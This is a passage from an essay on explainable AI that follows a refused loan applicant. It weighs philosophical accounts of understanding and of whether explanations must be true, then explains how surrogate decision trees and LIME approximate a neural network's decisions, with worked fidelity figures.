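In the lender example, Sullivan's distinction separates working out what would change the decision from being able to act on it. If the applicant correctly works out that $3,000 less debt would have got her approved, lacking the $3,000 doesn't reduce her understanding. Similarly, a regulator can understand how a network discriminates without being able to repair it.

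### Understanding one refusal

The accounts so far leave open how much of the network an applicant has to understand in order to understand her own refusal. Páez argues that she needs some objectual understanding of the network itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand why something happened, a person must be able to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
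2. Her ability to answer them depends largely on an objectual understanding of the wider subject. For global warming, she needs a basic understanding of the structure, chemistry and behaviour of the atmosphere.
3. So understanding why something happened is objectual understanding at a local level, as Grimm had argued.
4. The wider subject to which a model's decision belongs is the model.
5. So understanding a decision requires some degree of objectual understanding of the model.

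Step 3 doesn't strictly follow from the first two. Reading, for example, depends on seeing but isn't a kind of seeing. Páez can still reach his conclusion without step 3, because the dependence in step 2 is enough.

Step 2 faces a more direct challenge. The lender could give the applicant a screen where she changes her details and sees how the decision changes. She could then answer what-if questions without any wider understanding. Páez says this isn't genuine counterfactual reasoning, because people who tinker with the inputs only generalise from a few cases. Genuine counterfactual reasoning, in Páez's view, is "purely theoretical" and relies on knowledge of how the model works.

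"Purely theoretical" seems too strong. Running the network on a slightly different application shows what it would have decided, and no theory could answer that question better. But Páez is right that the applicant who does this is looking up an answer. She shows understanding only when she can predict the result for an application she hasn't tried.

The applicant could understand her refusal while grasping very little of the network. Suppose the network refuses everyone who has gone bankrupt in the past year, whatever else is in their application, and the developer has confirmed this on thousands of varied cases. The loan officer tells her about the rule and adds that the network would have approved her without the bankruptcy. She can now say that she would still have been refused with a higher income, a smaller loan or a longer credit history. She understands her refusal fairly well, but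 she has no idea how the network treats debt, income or anything else for people who haven't gone bankrupt.

Páez could answer that her understanding is local, and that she grasps the one part of the network's behaviour on which her refusal depended. That reply is fair, but it makes his conclusion much weaker than it first sounds, because "some degree" of objectual understanding can then amount to a single rule about the inputs, with nothing about the hidden layers. Similarly, the man whose house burned down understands the fire because he knows a little about batteries, and he doesn't need to know the chemistry of combustion.

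Most refusals are probably less simple. If the applicant's debt, short credit history and one late payment together caused the refusal, how much the late payment mattered depends on the other two. She can't say what would have happened without it unless she knows how the three combine. How much of the network she has to grasp therefore depends on how many inputs interact in her case. The developer could estimate that number by varying those inputs and checking whether the decision changes.

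### Understanding as success in use

In 2019 Páez treated the ability to reason about what-if questions as a sign of understanding. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he goes further and describes understanding as a success concept. To understand a complex object, a person has to identify its parts and how they depend on one another well enough to use that knowledge. They can use it to reason about what-if questions, build a simpler model, or repair, improve, profit from or game a system. Success has no single benchmark because people use systems for different things.

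Páez ties understanding much more closely to action than some computer scientists and lawyers have. For him, acting successfully on an explanation is one way people show that they understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, by contrast, proposed counterfactual explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand".

But people can succeed without understanding. The applicant might pay off $3,000 because the lender's letter told her to, reapply, and get her loan. Páez wouldn't count this as understanding, since he says people learn from counterfactual methods how to change an output but not why it changes. So success can't be enough on his account either. It has to come from the person's own grasp of how the parts depend on one another. Read this way, his later view combines the objectual account of what understanding is with the ability account of how to tell whether someone has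 it. This is more plausible than requiring success alone, but whenever someone succeeds and we don't know why, we again have to ask what "grasp" means.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), which is about large language models, ties explanation to use in a different way. It draws on the idea that what a thing is, such as a hammer, can't be separated from skilled use of it, and so it locates explanation in public interaction between people rather than inside a model. On this account, a good explanation establishes what is going on and what happens next, so that people can coordinate and put things right.

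This account fits the conversation between the loan officer and the applicant quite well. If they agree that the applicant's file contains an error and that she should send a bank statement, the explanation has succeeded. The account fits the regulator less well, because she has to find out whether the network discriminates, and people can coordinate smoothly even when they share a wrong answer.

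### Six abilities for explainable AI

Speith and colleagues developed an ability account specifically for XAI. They aim to describe understanding in a way that is useful to the field, rather than to define what it is, and they set four criteria for such an account. Research in the disciplines involved in XAI should support it, and it should cover the different forms of understanding that people need in different situations. Researchers should be able to use it to measure understanding. It should also help show how understanding contributes to the things people want from AI, such as fairness.

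To meet the first criterion, Speith and colleagues looked at how several disciplines treat understanding. In philosophy, Hills lists abilities such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases. Educational psychologists rank what students can do, from remembering to creating. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask whether someone perceives what is around her, comprehends it and can predict what will happen next. Speith and colleagues took the overlap between these lists as support for an account based on abilities, and the differences as a reason to draw up a list specific to XAI.

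The list has six clusters of abilities, shown here with examples from the lender:

- Recognising: she can tell what a piece of information refers to. The loan officer knows that the number on her screen is a risk score and that a high one is bad.
- Assessing: she can judge whether an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate or unreasonable. The applicant notices that the network has relied on a debt she has already repaid.
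- Predicting: she can anticipate what the system will do. The loan officer can tell, before running an application, that the network will probably refuse it.
- Intervening: she can act on the system or its inputs to get a result she wants. The applicant changes her finances so that the network approves her, or the developer changes the network.
- Explaining: she can say what caused an output or how the system works. The loan officer tells the applicant why the network refused her.
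- Designing: she can specify which components a system needs, how to organise them and how they work together to meet its requirements.

The developer of the lender's network doesn't have the last of these abilities, designing. Speith and colleagues say that training a deep neural network isn't enough to count as designing it, because a designer must be able to specify how the system functions.

They arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. Abilities higher up tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. A developer who knows nothing about lending might be able to explain an output but not assess whether it was appropriate. The goal of an explanation should be whichever ability serves the stakeholder's purpose, which won't always be the one at the top.

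Speith and colleagues illustrate this with April, a job applicant whom a company rejects with the help of an AI hiring system. To find out whether the decision was fair, April needs to be able to assess what led to it, especially whether protected characteristics played a part. To do better in the next round, she needs to be able to intervene, for instance by acquiring a skill and updating her application. Sam, an external auditor, has to assess statistical properties of the system's overall behaviour and predict that its outputs will remain fair. A developer correcting an unfair system needs to be able to intervene in its internal processing.

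Under Sullivan's distinction, one of these categories seems to mix the cognitive with the practical. Working out which change would get April an interview is a cognitive ability, but making that change by acquiring the skill is mostly a practical matter. A company that wants to know whether April understands its system should test only whether she can work out the change.

Speith and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that someone can understand a system without having the abilities, for instance because she lacks the language to explain it. They largely concede this but reply that abilities are still a useful way to specify understanding. This is probably good enough for setting a goal, as long as nobody treats failure on one ability as proof that a person understands nothing.

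The second is that someone can appear to have the abilities without understanding. She might parrot an explanation or predict outputs by luck. Speith and colleagues answer that this isn't really explaining or predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or to predict a range of new cases. The lender would need to take some care here, because its network approves 80% of applicants, and a loan officer who always predicted "approve" would usually be right.

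The third objection comes from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who thinks we should stop trying to define terms like explainability and pursue what we want directly, such as fair systems. Speith and colleagues reply with Langer and colleagues' distinction between a system being fair and people being able to tell that it is. Even when a system is fair, people may need an explanation to find that out. Speith and colleagues also point out that many aims involve the same abilities, so describing those abilities once saves work.

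The abilities don't all have to belong to one person. April may need the hiring manager to explain the decision before she can assess it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines a group as having collective understanding when its members understand complementary things, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can keep doing all this as evidence or membership changes. A database that contains the answer isn't enough unless people can connect it with what they are able to do. At the lender, the developer may know how the network treats short credit histories, while the loan officer knows which applicants have good reasons for a short history. The applicant benefits from this knowledge only if one of them knows to ask the other.

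### What the refused applicant must be able to do

Suppose the network refused the applicant because her debt was too high for a two-year credit history, and would have approved her with the same debt if her history had been longer.

On the simplest explanation-based account, she has to know that reason. The lender could tell her in a one-sentence letter and check by asking her to repeat it. On Riaz's more demanding version, she also has to know why somewhat different applications would have had different outcomes, which makes the account nearly as hard to satisfy as its rivals.

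On the objectual account, she has to see how debt and credit history work together in cases like hers, so that she doesn't mistake $3,000 for a limit that applies to everyone. The lender might use a chart to show her this, and she wouldn't have to be able to put it into words.

On the ability account, she has to answer questions that the letter didn't answer, such as whether paying off $1,500 and waiting a year would be enough, or whether a higher income would have helped. She has to do better than someone who has read only the decision, but she doesn't have to get every answer right.

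On Páez's later account, she must also be able to use her knowledge, and the list from Speith and colleagues helps specify what she must be able to use it for. To reapply, she needs to be able to work out a change that would get her approved. To contest the refusal, she needs to be able to assess whether it was appropriate, and knowing how to get approved next time isn't enough for that.

The ability account, with abilities chosen to fit the applicant's purpose, is the most useful for a lender that has to set a goal, because the lender can check whether she has those abilities. But the objectual account explains why the short letter may fail her even if she only wants the loan. Suppose the letter says that $3,000 less debt would have been enough, and that the network measures credit history from a person's oldest open account. She pays off $3,000 on her oldest credit card and, to be safe,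 closes it. This shortens her credit history, and the network refuses her again. To avoid this, she would have had to know that the two inputs were connected.

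## Deciding whether an explanation must be true

Everything the lender told the applicant about her debt and credit history was true, and she still got a second refusal. It is less clear whether the lender may ever tell her something false.

Suppose the developer has trained a small decision tree to imitate the network, and the loan officer reads a rule off it: refuse anyone with less than three years of credit history who owes more than 40% of her annual income. The applicant earns $40,000 and owes $19,000. Under both the rule and the network, she would have to owe $3,000 less to be approved. But the rule is a false description of the network, which has no cut-off at three years and treats a one-year history more harshly than a two-year one. The rule correctly predicts that she will be approved if she pays off $3,000 and keeps all her accounts open. It wrongly predicts the same if she also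 closes her oldest card, because doing so shortens her credit history.

Philosophers use "factivity" for the condition that an explanation, or the content of someone's understanding, must be true. Under a strict version, the loan officer could not give the rule as the reason for the refusal.

### Why philosophers required truth

Hempel held that the statement of what happened and the statements that explain it must all be true. The usual argument for this, as Páez reports it, is that we would otherwise have to accept explanations that cite phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and the theory fitted much of what they saw. They said that a candle under a jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. In fact, phlogiston does not exist, and the candle goes out because it runs short of oxygen. A chemist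 who cited phlogiston could correctly predict that the candle would go out, but could not explain why.

Someone can accept this condition for explanations and still reject it for understanding, as Páez does.

### How much has to be true

Philosophers hold three main positions on whether understanding requires truth. Strict factivists think everything a person understands must be true. According to Mizrahi's *Idealizations and scientific understanding* (2012), philosophers of science have mostly treated understanding as a kind of knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Moderate factivists, including Jonathan Kvanvig and Mizrahi, require truth only of the central claims. Non-factivists, such as Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, think a literal falsehood can be an essential part of someone's understanding.

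Factivists and non-factivists disagree mainly about idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods that scientists build into their models. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, call the ideal gas law arguably the front line of the debate. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and the model behind it treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. Real molecules do both, but the law is still accurate for most gases at ordinary pressures. A moderate factivist can call the claim about points peripheral and say that the central claim is true, namely that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A non-factivist can answer that the law itself, not just a background assumption, is strictly false of every real gas.

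In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) calls a factive conception of understanding "unduly restrictive" because it doesn't do justice to a science that relies on idealised models. Elsewhere she calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". *Understanding Realism* describes her later book, *True Enough*, as arguing that we need a non-factive conception of understanding to make sense of what science achieves with idealisations.

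According to Elgin, a model can be true enough in three ways, and the loan officer's rule could qualify in each way. The model may be approximately true, as the rule would be if the network's real cut-off were close to 40% for most people with short histories. It may be false only in respects that don't matter, such as when the rule draws a sharp line but the network's treatment changes gradually. Or it may be false only in cases that nobody involved cares about, such as histories shorter than the applicant's, provided she keeps her oldest account. Elgin adds that a model can be true enough for one purpose and not for another. This leaves open how to tell which falsehoods are acceptable, and *SIDEs* (2024) proposes a framework for doing so.

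In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik argues that researchers understand better when they idealise factors that make a difference but are unimportant to their immediate interests. She therefore expects scientists to keep using many different representations of the same thing, each suited to a specific aim. On her view, the loan officer might give the applicant a rule that treats all short histories alike. The developer might give the regulator a rule that distinguishes between them, since the regulator may want to know how the network treats recent immigrants.

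### A fire, a bridge and a map

Even philosophers who relax the requirement of truth for understanding a whole subject mostly keep it for understanding why a particular event happened. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down, however coherent his explanation is.

Páez thinks Pritchard's case works only because it is so simple. He imagines an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but we would hardly deny that she can understand the collapse. He also mentions an economist who successfully explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model that can't be literally true. He concludes that it becomes doubtful whether truth is required once people need theories and idealised models, as they do with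 machine learning.

The bridge example doesn't seem to support such a broad conclusion. Newtonian physics is badly wrong for objects moving at nearly the speed of light, but its errors are too small to matter for a bridge. Suppose the engineer correctly finds that a corroded bolt gave way under the weight of the traffic. If she had blamed a sound bolt instead, she would be in the same position as the man who blamed vandals. But her central claim is true, so a moderate factivist can accept her account despite the small errors in its physics.

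The example of the economist supports Páez better. Her model might treat millions of households as one household with perfect foresight, and it may be hard to name a true central claim that remains without that assumption. A moderate factivist would have to find one or deny that the economist understands the rise in inflation.

Páez introduces his proposal with a subway map that distorts distances, and this example is harder to assign to either side. A passenger who concludes that two stations are close together because they are close on the map has misunderstood the city. Her understanding of the subway seems to consist of what the map gets right, but she can take that in only because the designer distorted the rest. The distortion could therefore be part of her understanding or only a means to it.

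### Falsehoods as a means to true beliefs

Many factivists reply that an idealisation is only a means to understanding. In *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019), Sullivan and Khalifa argued that idealisations, in so far as they are false, have no epistemic value for understanding. They may have other value, such as making a problem easier to handle. Other factivists distinguish how a falsehood relates to a phenomenon from whether it is part of the content of anyone's understanding of that phenomenon. On their view, an idealisation can enable someone to understand a gas without being even a peripheral part of what she understands.

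This reply fits the applicant's case quite well. From the loan officer's rule, she might learn that her debt counted heavily because her credit history was short. That belief is true, and once she has it, she could forget the 40% figure and still understand her refusal just as well.

Tolerating a falsehood is different from giving it credit. Doyle and colleagues define non-factivists as holding that radical departures from the truth are not always barriers to understanding. Someone could accept that and still agree with Sullivan and Khalifa that the falsehood adds nothing of epistemic value. (Khalifa is an author of both papers.) For the lender, whether a falsehood hinders the applicant matters much more than whether it deserves any credit for her success.

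Kuorikoski and Ylikoski offer another way to take truth into account. They equate understanding with the ability to draw correct what-if inferences, so they would judge the applicant's answers to what-if questions. It would count towards her understanding if she said, correctly, that $3,000 less debt would have got her approved, and against it if she said, wrongly, that she could also close her oldest card without harm.

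Páez doubts that an account based on what-if questions can require truth, because many answers to such questions can't be verified. For example, nobody can rerun the twentieth century without burning coal to see what would have happened. We accept such answers because they follow from a theory or a causal model, and evidence can't confirm either beyond doubt. He prefers de Regt's standard, which requires an intelligible theory and inferences that are consistent and fit the evidence.

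That objection applies to the climate, but much less to the lender's network, because the developer can enter the application again with $3,000 less debt and see what the network decides. As Oh and Jin insist, her result doesn't establish anything about borrowers. But it is a true answer to a question about the network, and she didn't need a theory to get it.

### Whether opaque models put the truth out of reach

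Páez has a more ambitious argument, which is that for opaque models the condition of truth can't be met at all. In machine learning, he writes, "in principle, it is impossible to satisfy the factivity condition" for understanding why a model made a decision. Put together from his 2019 paper and *Axe the X in XAI*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To give a true explanation of a decision, someone needs access either to the inner workings of the model or to the complete set of factors that determined the decision.
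2. Nobody can verify the parameters in the hidden layers, because many different settings would produce equivalent models.
3. Many opaque models involve randomness, so even someone who examined the training data and every weight couldn't understand a specific decision.
4. The model's function is so complex, with perhaps millions of interdependent values, that nobody can trace a decision to particular causes within it.
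5. So nobody can give a true explanation of a decision.
6. People can still come to understand opaque models and their decisions with the help of simplified models.
7. So understanding them doesn't require a true explanation.

Step 2 fails because the developer can read the parameters from the lender's file. Páez relies on a textbook point about identifiability. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and neural networks generally aren't. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, would change the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

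Páez also mentions that many different settings reach similar accuracy. Two such networks might disagree about this applicant, so it matters which one refused her, but again the developer can find out by looking at the file. The applicant can't, and perhaps the regulator can't either, because the lender keeps the file private, which has nothing to do with neural networks as such.

Step 3 conflates randomness in training with randomness in use. Training typically starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so retraining the lender's network might produce one that approves the applicant. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and a network like the lender's always gives the same output for the same application. Páez grants this in *Axe the X in XAI*, where he writes that "the trained model does not behave stochastically". Earlier in the same chapter, however,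 he claims that a bank's model might not give the same predictions for the same inputs. He also points out that LIME, the method that fits a linear model around one case, can give different results when repeated, but that variation comes from LIME's random sampling, not from the network.

Some systems draw random numbers when they are in use. Even then, a true explanation could give the probabilities, or the developer could record the numbers the system drew.

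Step 4 is the strongest of the three reasons. Strictly speaking, the developer can trace the refusal through the network by calculating what every unit contributed, but she can't say what those contributions mean in terms of debts and late payments. That concerns whether anyone can make sense of the truth, while step 5 claims that nobody can state it.

This leaves the weaker claim that a full account of how the network reached its decision would be true but too complex for anyone to grasp. That is still a serious problem for the lender, but it doesn't show that the lender has to choose between a false explanation and none, because a true account can be partial. The owner of the burned house in Pritchard's example would understand the fire fairly well if he knew about the faulty wiring, even though the fire also needed oxygen, dry timber and many other things. Step 1 leaves out this possibility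 because it requires the *complete* set of factors. Some philosophers did require completeness, as Salmon did for explanations that rely on probabilities. But someone can insist that an explanation be true without insisting that it be complete.

Short statements about a network can be both true and useful. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes this point against Durán and Jongsma, who argue that nobody can know whether an explanation of an opaque model is correct without a further method to check it, and then another to check that method. Buijsman agrees that decision trees and linear approximations may not match the model. He sees no such problem with counterfactual explanations, because they correctly identify the smallest change that would alter the output, given a chosen measure of the size of a change. The statement about $3,000 is a counterfactual explanation.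 He says the same of feature attribution in general, which seems too generous because LIME's attributions come from a linear approximation.

It is an open question whether anyone can also find short, true descriptions of what happens inside a network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the goal of research on networks' internals as explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model's real workings. They argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. They also think this research can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds. Páez was wrong to call the task impossible in principle if the conjecture holds, but he may have been right about the inside of the network if it fails. Even then, the lender could still truthfully describe how its decisions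 vary with its inputs.

### Complexity and explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give a different reply to Páez in *What is Interpretability?*. They claim that added complexity never makes anything less explainable, and they call this the indefeasibility thesis.

Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel ball bearing that moves across a table. We can explain this by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that somebody has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace the simple law with several detailed ones, and add the distance to the magnet and the friction of the table. Her explanation would be harder to follow, but Erasmus and colleagues would still count it as an explanation because the bearing's movement follows from true laws and facts. Falsehood, however, does disqualify an explanation. For example, the false claim that only hexed salt dissolves can't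 explain why some salt dissolved.

They apply this to a real 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue density in mammograms. In clinical use, its classifications matched expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. Their explanation of a single classification would be the full list of weights and input values, plus the rule that the network outputs the most probable category.

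No radiologist could take in such a list. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, but they count it as a failure of understanding, which depends partly on the person, rather than a failure of explanation. They think understanding something requires an explanation of it, but that people can have an explanation and still not understand.

The philosopher Yunus Prasetya objected that the thesis fails on Philip Kitcher's account, in which science explains by deriving many phenomena from few patterns of argument. A long description of one network adds much complexity and accounts for little besides that network's outputs. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that such a description may unify our beliefs less well, but "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". In their view, an explanatory derivation must belong to a set that unifies our beliefs, but not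 necessarily to the set that unifies them best. This saves the thesis, but Kitcher's test then rules out very little.

Erasmus and colleagues conclude from the thesis that opaque models can be explained in the ordinary scientific sense. Páez answers that this conclusion is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the decision, known or unknown, since every decision has something that produced it. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this version is trivial but say they aren't defending it. They mean explanations that people can actually give. Páez says that version is false because nobody can check whether a description of the hidden layers is true. This repeats step 2 of his own argument and fails for the same reason. His separate objection that weights aren't general laws is stronger, but it applies only to their use of Hempel.

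Erasmus and colleagues also offer a causal version, in which each layer's operations are causal processes and the signals between units are causal interactions. Páez replies that this is only an analogy, because what happens in a network is mathematics. A physical computer carries out the calculation, but it may use different physical elements each time. He then asks why they didn't choose an account like James Woodward's, which explains an outcome by how it depends on other things and needs no physical mechanism. The question is a good one, but it weakens his own case. If the developer can show, by changing the applicant's debt, that the network's decision depends on it, she can give a true explanation of Woodward's kind. Páez would reply that this explanation leaves out why the decision depends on debt.

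Erasmus and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether an explanation must be true, at least for a developer who has the file. For people like the applicant, who couldn't use such an explanation, they recommend interpretation, by which they mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to build an approximation model, such as a decision tree.

So both sides would give the applicant a decision tree. Páez thinks the tree is false but true enough. Erasmus and colleagues can say that the tree truly explains what it would itself decide and, because it approximates the network, may also help her understand the network. But they can't say that the tree's rule is the true reason she was refused. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez calls it "largely irrelevant" whether we use the word "explanation" for such aids.

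### What the lender may tell the applicant

The three positions differ less in practice than one might expect. Suppose that the size of the loan made no difference to the refusal, and that the loan officer is considering four statements:

| What the loan officer might tell her | Strict factivist | Moderate factivist | Elgin or Potochnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With $3,000 less debt and nothing else changed, the network would have approved you." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
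| "The network refuses anyone with under three years of credit history who owes more than 40% of her income." | No | Only if the exact cut-offs are peripheral | Yes, if the rule is true enough for what she plans to do |
| "A simple rule that agrees with the network on most applicants would refuse you, because your history is short and you owe more than 40% of your income." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The network refused you because you asked for too large a loan." | No | No | No |

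Nobody permits the statement about the size of the loan. Like blaming vandals for an electrical fire, it is false about the thing the applicant wants to understand. She might respond by asking for a smaller loan and be refused again.

The positions disagree only about the rule stated as a fact about the network. A moderate factivist has to decide which claims are central. If the applicant only wants to know what kind of problem she has, the central claim is that debt counts more heavily against people with short histories, and the loan officer may give her the rule. If she is about to pay off debt until she reaches 40%, the cut-off is also central and must be correct for her. Factivists who treat falsehoods as a means would let the loan officer teach with the rule, as long as the applicant doesn't end up believing that the network contains it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would want to know which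 questions she then answers correctly.

If the loan officer describes the rule as a rough imitation of the network, her false statement becomes true, so even a strict factivist can let her show the applicant the decision tree. The extra clause seems worth adding. But the applicant learns less from the qualified statement about why the network refused her, because a rule that agrees with the network on most applicants might be wrong about the change she has in mind. On Elgin's view, too, the loan officer can't tell whether the rule is true enough until she knows what the applicant intends to do. If the applicant mentions that she may close her oldest card, the loan officer has to tell her that the rule no longer holds.

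## Building an approximation model for a stakeholder

The loan officer took her rule from a decision tree that the developer had trained to imitate the network. How far she can rely on the rule depends on how the developer built and tested the tree, and on whether the developer told her which applicants the tree doesn't fit.

The tree is a global approximation model because it covers all applicants. A local approximation model imitates the network only for applications close to a particular application, such as the refused applicant's.

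### Growing a tree from the network's decisions

Call the network *f* and the simple model *g*. (Oh and Jin used *f* for the true relation between borrowers and repayment, which isn't needed here.) The developer can build *g* in six steps:

1. She collects inputs. These can be real applications, plus artificial ones that resemble them.
2. She runs *f* on each input and records the decision as its label. She ignores the data on who repaid, because she is modelling the network and not the borrowers.
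3. She fits *g* to those labels, with a limit on its size, such as a tree of at most 15 nodes.
4. She runs *f* and *g* on applications that she kept back, and calculates the fidelity of *g*, which is the number of cases where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) divided by the number of cases.
5. If the fidelity is too low, she allows a larger tree. If the intended readers can't follow the tree, she tries a smaller one.
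6. She writes down which applicants and which uses the tree is good for.

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite global approximations from as early as 1996. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) gives a later method, which extracts a decision tree from any model that can be run. The algorithm starts with a single leaf that gives the majority answer for everyone. It then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a question of the form "is this input at most *t*?", choosing the input and the threshold *t* that best separate the target model's answers.

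The algorithm measures separation with Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. The lender's network approves 80% of applicants, so the impurity at the start is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants owe more than 40% of their income, and the network refuses 170 of them but only 30 of the other 700. Splitting the applicants at that 40% threshold lowers the average impurity to about 0.20. If no other question lowers it further, the tree's first split is on debt.

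Each split leaves fewer cases to learn from. After five yes-or-no questions, a tree built from 1,000 applications has an average of about 30 per leaf, and it starts to fit chance patterns in those 30. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by generating artificial inputs that meet all the conditions leading to a leaf and using the target model to label them. On a small prostate cancer dataset, the resulting tree had a fidelity of 0.90 to a random forest (a model that combines many trees), compared with 0.82 for a tree grown by a standard method. Fidelity here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

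Artificial inputs can describe impossible cases. The method draws each feature independently within a cluster of similar cases, so for the lender it might produce a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history. The network would still label this case, and the tree might use up a branch fitting that label.

Their main test was a random forest that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type II diabetes. Oddly, the extracted tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have helped them lower their risk, while the others might not have known they were at risk. The effect appeared in both the data and the forest. None of the inputs involved ranked among the forest's 40 most influential, because they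 mattered only within that one group of patients. This is a good argument for a global tree, since the problem would not have shown up in a ranking of inputs.

### What a fidelity of 93% means

Suppose the lender's developer tests her tree on 1,000 applicants she kept back, of whom the network approves 800.

| Applicants | Number | Tree agrees with the network on | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
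| Self-employed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 870 | 97% |

A model that approved every applicant would agree with the network on 800 of the 1,000 applicants and explain nothing, so the tree's 93% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The tree is still a large improvement, with 70 disagreements instead of 200.

The 93% figure is right for the loan officer only when she knows nothing about the applicant, but she normally knows whether he is self-employed. She can expect the tree to match the network about 97% of the time if he isn't, and about 60% of the time if he is, which is little better than tossing a coin. The test included only 100 self-employed applicants, so the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

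The refused applicant needs to know how often the tree matches the network's refusals, which the table doesn't show. The network refused 200 people, and the 70 disagreements could all be among them or all among the people it approved, so the tree matches between 65% and 100% of the refusals. The developer should calculate the exact figure from her data, because refused applicants are the ones who ask for explanations.

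The self-employed make up 10% of the applicants but 40 of the 70 disagreements, so the regulator can't find out how the network treats them by reading the tree. The disagreements don't show that the network treats them unfairly, but if she looked for discrimination only in the tree, she might miss it. The developer could build a separate tree for the self-employed, or tell everyone that the existing one doesn't apply to self-employed applicants.

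None of these figures measures whether the tree correctly predicts the effect of changing an application. The tree correctly refuses the applicant, but it is wrong about what happens if she closes her oldest card. The developer could test for this by including altered applications in the held-out set, with some debts paid off and some accounts closed.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with what actually happens. Suppose the network correctly predicted whether 900 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. The tree disagrees with the network on 70. If the network was wrong about all 70, the tree is right about 970 applicants, and if the network was right about all 70, the tree is right about only 830. So a tree with 93% fidelity could be more or less accurate than the network. Even if it were more accurate, its predictions in those 70 cases wouldn't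 help the applicant understand the network, because the network decided them differently.

A tree can also faithfully imitate a bad model. The diabetes forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 when Bastani and colleagues compared its predictions with actual diagnoses. A perfect copy of it would have predicted diabetes just as badly, but would have been useful for finding out why.

### Approximating one decision

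LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, imitates the target model only near one input. It begins by describing the input in terms that a person can follow. Let *x* be the application as the network receives it, and let *x′* be a list of ones and zeros that records which understandable components are present. Ribeiro and colleagues used words in a text and patches of an image as components. For the applicant, they might be "owes more than 40% of her income", "credit history under three years" and "one late payment", so that *x′* = (1, 1, 1). LIME then does the following:

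1. It makes many altered versions of *x′* by switching off some of the ones at random. One such version, *z′*, might be (0, 1, 1).
2. It turns each *z′* back into a full application, *z*, and runs the target model on it. Here *f*(*z*) is the network's probability of approval, not just its yes or no.
3. It gives each *z* a weight that depends on how close it is to *x*.
4. It fits a linear model, *g*, that predicts *f*(*z*) from *z′* using only a few components.

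Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation, ξ(*x*), as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*G* is the class of simple models to choose from, here linear ones, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω(*g*) measures how complex *g* is. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the total as small as possible. For linear models, they define *L* as a weighted sum of squared errors over the set *Z* of altered versions:

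*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², where πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

*D* is a measure of distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A version identical to *x* gets a weight of 1, one at distance σ gets 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. The linear model is *g*(*z′*) = *w* · *z′*, where *w* holds one coefficient for each component. Ω(*g*) is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* components and zero otherwise, which rules out long explanations. Since an exact solution would take too long to compute, LIME first picks *K* components with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

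For the lender, step 2 requires a choice that could change the result. Switching off "owes more than 40% of her income" might mean setting her debt to exactly 40% of her income, or to a typical borrower's level.

A linear model also approximates interactions poorly. Suppose the developer uses only the first two components, weights all four combinations equally, and lets *g* include a constant. The best linear fit starts at 0.95 and subtracts 0.30 for high debt and 0.30 for a short history.

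| Debt over 40%? | History under three years? | Network's probability of approval | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| No | No | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, the linear model gives the right decision in all four cases. But it makes debt and history look separately harmful, when only the combination hurts her. She might both reduce her debt and wait another year, although either would have been enough. A tree with two questions would represent this case exactly.

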